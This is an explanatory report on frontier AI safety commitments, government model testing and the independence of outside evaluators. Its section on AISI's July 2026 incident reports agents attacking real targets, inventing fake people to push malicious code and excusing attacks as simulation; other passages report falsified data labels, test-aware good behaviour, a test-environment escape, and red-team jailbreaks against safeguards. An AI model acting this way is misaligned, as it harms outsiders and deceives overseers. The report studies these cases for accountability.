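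The scores cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September averaged about 43% to 45%, depending on the version of the figures. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Membership itself earns two of the 30 points, but that explains only a small part of the gap of more than 30 percentage points between members and the other companies. More likely, the White House first approached the companies that were already doing the most safety work. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

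A fairer test would score the same companies on the same 30 indicators using evidence from before July 2023, and would add similar companies that never signed. Without that comparison, a high score could come entirely from work a company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did and what they changed because of it. The accounts of the Joint Commitment of September 2026 mention no such report.

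### A more forgiving check, and a harsher one

Whether companies have kept a vague promise depends largely on who reads it. In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the news site Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. His example in the site's article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, was the promise to reward outsiders who report faults. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward programmes, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The promise was worded so loosely that the programmes arguably still complied.

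The two checks contradict each other on OpenAI's programme. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with the company's models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for fault reporting, on the grounds that it had widened the programme to include such problems. Both checks found that Microsoft and Meta had not shown that they tested for self-replication. Meta told Transformer that it tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication. That is a reasonable partial defence, but the pledge specifically mentions models copying themselves.

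The same article cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release, and that "we basically failed at the process". Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based on documents about a later model. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can run every test it promised and still leave too little time to act on the results, which a scorecard based on company documents would not show.

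### Where the scorecards disagree

Two other scorecards cover many of the same companies but measure different things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose, from the data they train on to who uses their models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies on the quality of their safety practices, regardless of what they promised.

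| | White House study | Transparency index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did companies publish evidence of keeping their 2023 promises? | How much do companies disclose? | How good are their safety practices? |
| Evidence | Company publications to December 2024 | Company reports and publications, 2025 | Public material and a company survey, to June 2026 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 100 yes-or-no indicators | Grades from seven experts, guided by 37 indicators |
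| Average | 53% | 41% | None given |
| Top | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Bottom | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14% | Mistral, F |
| Order of the four companies in all three | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |

Meta ranks last of the four every time, and Anthropic always ranks first or second. OpenAI's rank varies the most. It did well on the White House promises, many of which concern testing and sharing information with other companies and governments. It did worse on transparency. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not.

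IBM has the highest score in the transparency index's history, yet it met only 16 of the 30 White House indicators and scored zero on red-teaming, weight security and fault reporting. The two studies share two authors, so the gap is unlikely to reflect differences in the researchers' judgment. About a third of the transparency index covers the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, which the White House pledges hardly mention. A company can therefore be very open about how it built a model but disclose little about whether anyone tested it by attacking it before release.

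Transparency also seems to be falling. The average score in Wan and colleagues' index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, and Meta's score fell by 29 points in the last year. Some of the decline reflects a harder test, because the researchers replaced or revised 91 of the 100 indicators. They also added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, and only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and it no longer does.

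These scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into them. After Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores and received the companies' replies, the average rose by almost ten points, equivalent to about three of the 30 White House indicators.

The AI Safety Index, by contrast, lets reviewers consider bad conduct and practices that no pledge mentions, but each reviewer uses their own judgement to weight the evidence. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still be careful with its models. The low grades are therefore best read as the view of experts who want much more than companies have promised, not as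 findings that companies broke their promises.

### The Seoul promise, two years on

The Seoul commitment to publish safety frameworks is easier to check because it had a deadline of February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed at Seoul: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. The institute also told Mistral to publish a full framework. The other five had frameworks by then.

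The institute graded the frameworks B− for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C− for Meta, D for xAI, D− for Z.ai and F for Mistral. The reviewers' main complaint is that the documents often don't bind anyone. The Seoul promise was meant to tie release decisions to danger thresholds, but the reviewers found nothing in xAI's procedures that does this. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

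Many thresholds are also set in words rather than numbers. If Larkfield's framework had said that Heron must not give a novice "significant help" with a biological weapon, the company could have argued about what counts as significant after seeing the result. A numerical limit set in advance would have been harder to dispute. A company can still choose a test that its model is likely to pass, but outsiders can at least see whether the model exceeded the limit.

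Frameworks have become more comprehensive. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Meta's gives more detail on how it identifies risks. The institute raised Meta's overall grade from D to D+ but lowered four others, including OpenAI's, from C+ to C.

### Softer promises to stop

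The most serious change is to companies' pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their danger limits. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

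Companies are free to revise their own frameworks, so a revision does not automatically breach the Seoul commitments. But the Seoul promise to stop did not depend on what rivals were doing, so a company that will stop only if others do has promised less than the commitments require.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world may be no safer. In the game described in the first section, a player who cooperates whatever the other side does is easy to exploit, and cooperation lasts when each side's good behaviour depends on the other's. On this view, a conditional pause could be more believable than an unconditional one because a company might actually go through with it.

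That argument works only if each company can tell what the others are doing and knows what it has agreed to, and neither is true yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time on terms they can all verify. None has offered to go first, so the offers may never apply. The proposals also don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, yet for now they have replaced a promise that outsiders could have held the companies to.

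Some self-imposed limits have held under pressure. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is probably the clearest case in the institute's report of a company losing business to keep to a limit. It also shows that such limits are hard to check, even for the company. When reporters later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

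### OpenAI's safety teams

A framework also needs people with the time and authority to apply it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of that month the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

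OpenAI disputes the report. On 18 August a spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Next Web included this reply in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story by then. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

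This arrangement could work because experts who sit beside engineers may notice problems sooner, while a central safety team can end up writing warnings that engineers ignore. There is also some evidence that OpenAI's process still functioned. In early August, the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level OpenAI classed as critical. A safety framework is meant to prompt roughly this response, although The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

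The drawback is that responsibility becomes harder to trace. Regulators, reporters and staff could previously point to one team that was meant to judge catastrophic risk. Under the reported arrangement, several people inside the teams that build the product make that judgement, while the company prepares to sell shares to the public. The change also came at a bad time, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

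None of the pledges in force that summer required OpenAI to keep such a team. The closest was the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams, for which Wang and colleagues had already given OpenAI a zero. The Joint Commitment is more definite because it sets a December deadline for an internal safety team.

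## What happens when a government institute tests a company's model?

The scorecards above depend largely on what companies choose to write about themselves. Government institutes can test the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards removed and with access to the company's internal documents. They have found serious faults this way, including two that OpenAI fixed within a working day. But the company still decides whether a test takes place, how much the testers see and what to do about the results.

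### From agreement to publication

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the company. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

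In May 2026 CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Cybersecurity Dive called this a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had scrapped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. Officials from across the government can now take part in CAISI's tests, some of which take place in classified settings. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, later took down its press release about the agreements. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to "define, and publish, what it's testing for".

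AISI has worked in parallel since November 2023, also with companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it one. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the institute would rather help the industry develop technical standards than impose requirements on developers.

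Next the company decides what access to give. It might offer only the product that the public will use, or add versions without filters and documents explaining how the filters work. With only the filtered version of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, testers could learn that it refused their biology questions but not whether it could answer them without the filters. An unfiltered copy would show what someone could get from Heron after bypassing the filters or stealing the weights.

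*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published after its first year, describes how the institute tests models. AISI looks at whether a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how it affects people and society, how well it acts on its own, and how strong its safeguards are. Because companies allow little time for testing before a release, AISI divides the work into tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

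| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests, with other AI models marking many of the answers | A few days, or 1–2 weeks including checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailor the tests to the model, devise new attacks and do some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Red-team in full, and sometimes study how much the model helps people with a task | Several weeks |

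Larkfield, Heron's developer, gave the institute two weeks to test the model. That would be enough for the light tests and probably most of the standard ones, but not for a study with human volunteers, which is the most direct way to find out whether a novice can do more with Heron than with a search engine.

The tiers save time, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, the more careful tests may never happen. AISI says that how well the quick tests can replace the slow ones is an open scientific question. It also refuses to certify any model as safe, because it considers the science too young. A clean result therefore means only that one team did not find a problem with the access and time it had.

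The institute then reports to the company in private. The company decides what to fix and can invite the testers back to see whether the fix works. Control over the whole process divides roughly as follows:

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Both sides, since either can decline |
| Access | The company, which picks the model, the version, the dates and the inside information |
| Testing | The institute, within the access it has |
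| Private report | The institute |
| Fix | The company |
| Retest | The company before release. Afterwards the institute can also test the public version |
| Release | The company |
| Publication | Both, although the institute has to protect the company's confidential material |

### What testers found in ChatGPT and Claude

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown weaknesses in it in July 2025. They first thought the product's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but they then found a way to combine them with another kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could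 reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. An attack that works half the time is still serious, because two independent attempts would have a 75% chance of at least one success.

CAISI found both weaknesses in the released product, not during pre-deployment testing. Its early access had helped it understand how the system worked, which presumably made the later search easier. But users were still running the product with both weaknesses until CAISI reported them. If the agreement had ended on launch day, CAISI might never have found them.

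AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, trying to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for it. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

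AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters. By the end, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions, but only with sophisticated techniques. Developing one also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

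The testers had advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts, for example, and it notes that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding some of the faults. A dozen reports therefore doesn't mean the public had a dozen easy routes. But a determined attacker may have months, and inside access lets a small government team make up for having only weeks.

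Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get harmful answers out of its Claude models. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these, but it rebuilt the structure of its safeguards in response to one finding because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

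Anthropic gave the testers copies of its models with different levels of protection, notes on known weaknesses, and live scores from the filters. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods. Both companies concluded that a long collaboration finds more than a single test before launch. Anthropic also found that its public reward programme and the government teams complemented each other, because the public sent in many varied reports while the specialists found subtler faults.

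These are the companies' own accounts, and each company chose what to include. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the work and the non-public access, but it contains no findings and refers readers to the companies' websites. The general picture is still credible, because companies rarely gain from publicising flaws in their own products, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

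Cooperation is also easiest in cases like these. No company wants strangers taking over its customers' accounts, and a repair that takes a day costs little. Delaying a launch because a model was found to be too dangerous would cost far more, and neither company describes a finding that delayed a release. The 2025 work is good evidence that government testers find faults and that companies fix them, but much weaker evidence of how a company would respond to advice to delay a release.

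CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* noted that the two accounts came during a political retreat from AI safety, in which both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. It presented the collaborations as a sign that some safety work was continuing anyway.

### The US review and its unpublished rules

In 2026 the US government began building a second route for testing, without naming a role for CAISI. President Trump signed the executive order for it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

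The order gave officials 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the company releases the model to "other trusted partners";
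- help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect important systems.

The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to partners, which may be some time before the public release. If Larkfield gave its partners Heron a month before launch, the government could first see it about two months before launch. News reports usually shorten this to a review of up to 30 days before release.

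The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

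None of this is formally compulsory, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But in July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had started to dictate which organisations could use the newest models early. OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made that choice themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also says the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

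Both accounts may be accurate, because a request with no legal force can still be hard to refuse when the government making it is also a large customer. Anthropic knew this from losing its Pentagon contract.

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It did not disclose the testing metrics either (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to it. The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

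Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework apparently applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the company's employees have limited access.

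That last rule could help with the risks, described earlier, from models that a company uses internally before release. But it would apply only during the review, which would start late because the request is for nearly finished models. Larkfield's engineers might have been using Heron for months before the company submitted it. The launch date would also be close, making any serious change more expensive.

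Models with openly published weights appear to be exempt, which is odd from a safety standpoint. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall weights already downloaded, so a check before release matters more for open models. The exemption also covers the models that most worry Washington, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A possible defence is that Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA voluntarily anyway. American developers of open models are unsure whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

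People with otherwise different views have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

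Smaller developers also object that they are at a commercial disadvantage, because only a handful of companies attended the briefing and can now plan their releases around rules that their competitors have not read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

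Security is a good reason to keep part of the testing secret. To judge whether a model would help an attacker, officials have to work out how an attack might unfold and who might attempt it, which AISI notes often requires highly sensitive information. A published cyber benchmark could show hostile governments which attacks the NSA fears most. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

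These arguments for secrecy apply to the test questions and the intelligence behind them. They are not reasons to keep the public from knowing which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review lasts or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. The order itself makes much the same distinction, since it calls for a classified benchmarking process but not for a classified framework.

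### Seventeen days without British access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "because they're American companies".

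AISI regained access after 17 days. American developers could again give it models before release without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph.

A short head start for the US is defensible if a model can find unknown flaws in software that American hospitals and banks rely on. Someone has to repair those systems first, and every extra copy of the model might leak. But AISI had given OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards the year before, and a company that denies those testers access loses their help when faults are easiest to fix.

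The episode also showed that AISI can do little when access stops. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already declined once that month to submit a model. The institute depends on the goodwill of a few companies and a foreign government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it also study ways to verify what AI agents have done and help British testing firms grow.

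### The July 2026 incident

AISI had another problem that summer, which it caused itself. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The AI Security Institute published its *Incident Report* a week after discovering this.

The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI wanted to measure the most each model could do in the hands of a capable attacker, so it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. It had also deliberately left the agents connected to the internet, mainly so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. No one had set up live monitoring of the runs.

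| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10 (8%)** | **19** |

The gap between the models is large, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to others. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5.

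In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. GitHub, where much of this took place, confirmed that the actions broke its terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

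AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour.

The set-up partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for a legitimate solution.

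Anthropic did not blame the test alone either. In October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". On the same day, AISI's researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which they replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

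This weakens the comforting explanation that the model thought it was in a test. It also makes test results harder to interpret, because a model's written reasoning may contain an excuse for its conduct rather than the cause. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to the situation as a simulation.

Outside experts differed over how badly AISI had behaved. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the decision to disclose the incident, but he too thought it lacked purpose-built monitoring. Martin's criticism is hard to answer. AISI had a good reason to remove the filters and a fair one to allow internet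 access, but both choices made live monitoring more necessary. The institute concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what changed. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and AISI restricts what agents can reach online. It also now monitors tests in real time and has redesigned them. The redesign follows a principle set out in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

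The institute also planned an independent review by METR. When AISI published its August report, the two organisations were still deciding what the review would cover, so AISI had some say in the terms of its own review, much as companies do when AISI tests them.

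## How independent are the outside evaluators and auditors?

METR, which AISI chose to review its July incident, lists AISI among its funders. Ties like this are common because few groups can test frontier models, and most need money, access or goodwill from the organisations they evaluate. Private evaluators generally reach their own conclusions, and some have published very unwelcome ones. But developers nearly always choose the evaluators, decide what they see and check their reports before publication.

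### Four tests of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator? If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, can choose, it can avoid whoever was hardest on its last model.
2. Who pays? An evaluator that lives on Larkfield's fees has a reason to keep Larkfield happy.
3. What access does it get? Even a fearless evaluator can't report a fault in something it never saw.
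4. Who controls publication? Larkfield may act on a private finding, but customers and regulators can't.

The table applies these questions to METR, Apollo Research and two businesses, Irregular and Schellman. Irregular tests how well models can hack, and Schellman checks companies' security and AI controls for a fee.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular | Schellman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The client |
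| Who pays? | Donors, AISI and an EU contract. Developers give free use of their models | OpenAI offers pay to all its outside testers | It is a commercial company, and OpenAI offers pay to all its outside testers | The client |
| What access? | Whatever the developer agrees to, including some internal records | From three days with a near-final model to four months inside a company | Whatever the developer agrees to | Evidence within a scope agreed with the client |
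| Who controls publication? | METR writes the report, and the developer can check it for confidential material | The same | OpenAI approved its GPT-5 assessment before publication | The contract with the client |

None of the four chooses its own subjects or decides alone what it may see.

### Who chooses and who pays

METR is the most financially independent evaluator. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from the staff of frontier developers, or at their direction. Under an earlier, less strict policy, METR's head once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, if these stayed below half of its funding. Barnes conceded in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of the examples given there still applies, because developers let METR use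 their models for free. Long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power, so free access would be expensive to replace.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

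Other critics object to evaluators' beliefs, and Curi reports attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. Those links could lead an evaluator to overstate the risks, and friendships with company staff could make it too lenient. Both biases are hard to measure from outside. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement even if METR cut every social tie.

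Other evaluators take developers' money. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, though some decline. It adds that payment never depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable finding, but evaluators may still worry that an unfavorable one would lose them the next contract.

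Evaluators that refuse companies' money still need access to new models, and that access can put much the same pressure on them as a fee. Companies grant it voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. Without access, an evaluator has little to evaluate.

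### What evaluators get to see

Developers have a real reason to be careful about access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear theft and leaks, so evaluators lack the information they need. Their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in the answer, helped pay for the project.

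The paper uses three levels of access. Applied to Larkfield's model, Heron, they would look like this:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it could find out about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers, with basic documents | Whether Heron gives a dangerous answer, but not why |
| Grey-box | A partial view of the model's workings, the option to retrain it on chosen examples, and fuller documents | Whether a little retraining removes Heron's safeguards |
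| White-box | The weights, training data, design and internal test results | Whether Larkfield missed a fault that its own records reveal |

Deeper access to a model makes an assessment more accurate but usually makes a security failure worse. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could plant hidden behaviour or remove safeguards. They rate asking the model questions as among the least dangerous overall, but still see a high risk that someone will learn to bypass the safeguards. They present these ratings as indicative, and few rest on known attacks against evaluators.

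Proposed safeguards for giving evaluators access include secure environments that data can't leave, credentials that expire automatically, vetting of evaluators' staff, and records of each session. If these work, a developer's security concerns justify strict conditions on access more often than they justify refusing it. There is no shared standard for which conditions apply to which test, so each developer sets its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "sufficient access" but doesn't specify what that means.

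In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum approaches outside evaluation from the perspective of developers' needs. It describes developers bringing in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, with outside tests complementing internal ones rather than replacing them. To repeat a company's test properly, an evaluator may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact instructions and the scoring rules. The Forum says this is often hard to achieve, and some of the material may be too sensitive to share. Evaluators also lack common technical standards, so their results are hard to compare.

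Outside assessors can also review a company's methods without rerunning its tests, which takes fewer resources. OpenAI arranged such a review before it released gpt-oss, a model with open weights. It had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders had the resources to repeat that work. The assessors suggested changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewing methods is a good way to expose weak reasoning, but as the Forum points out, it can't catch mistakes made while running the tests.

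Testing time is also short, with some testers telling Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several evaluators often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they finish a large test. Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a test in which models had to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

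Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how short access can limit what an outside evaluator learns. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, OpenAI gave the group three days with a near-final version in 2026, and only two of those days included access to the model's written reasoning. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in a test, which may explain the good behavior. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

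Earlier in the year, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both decisions are evidence of its independence, since a group that wanted only to please AI developers could have published the good results and left out its doubts. They also show that an independent evaluator can establish little in a few days.

More time before release would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators to work inside the company during training, with the same access as employees.

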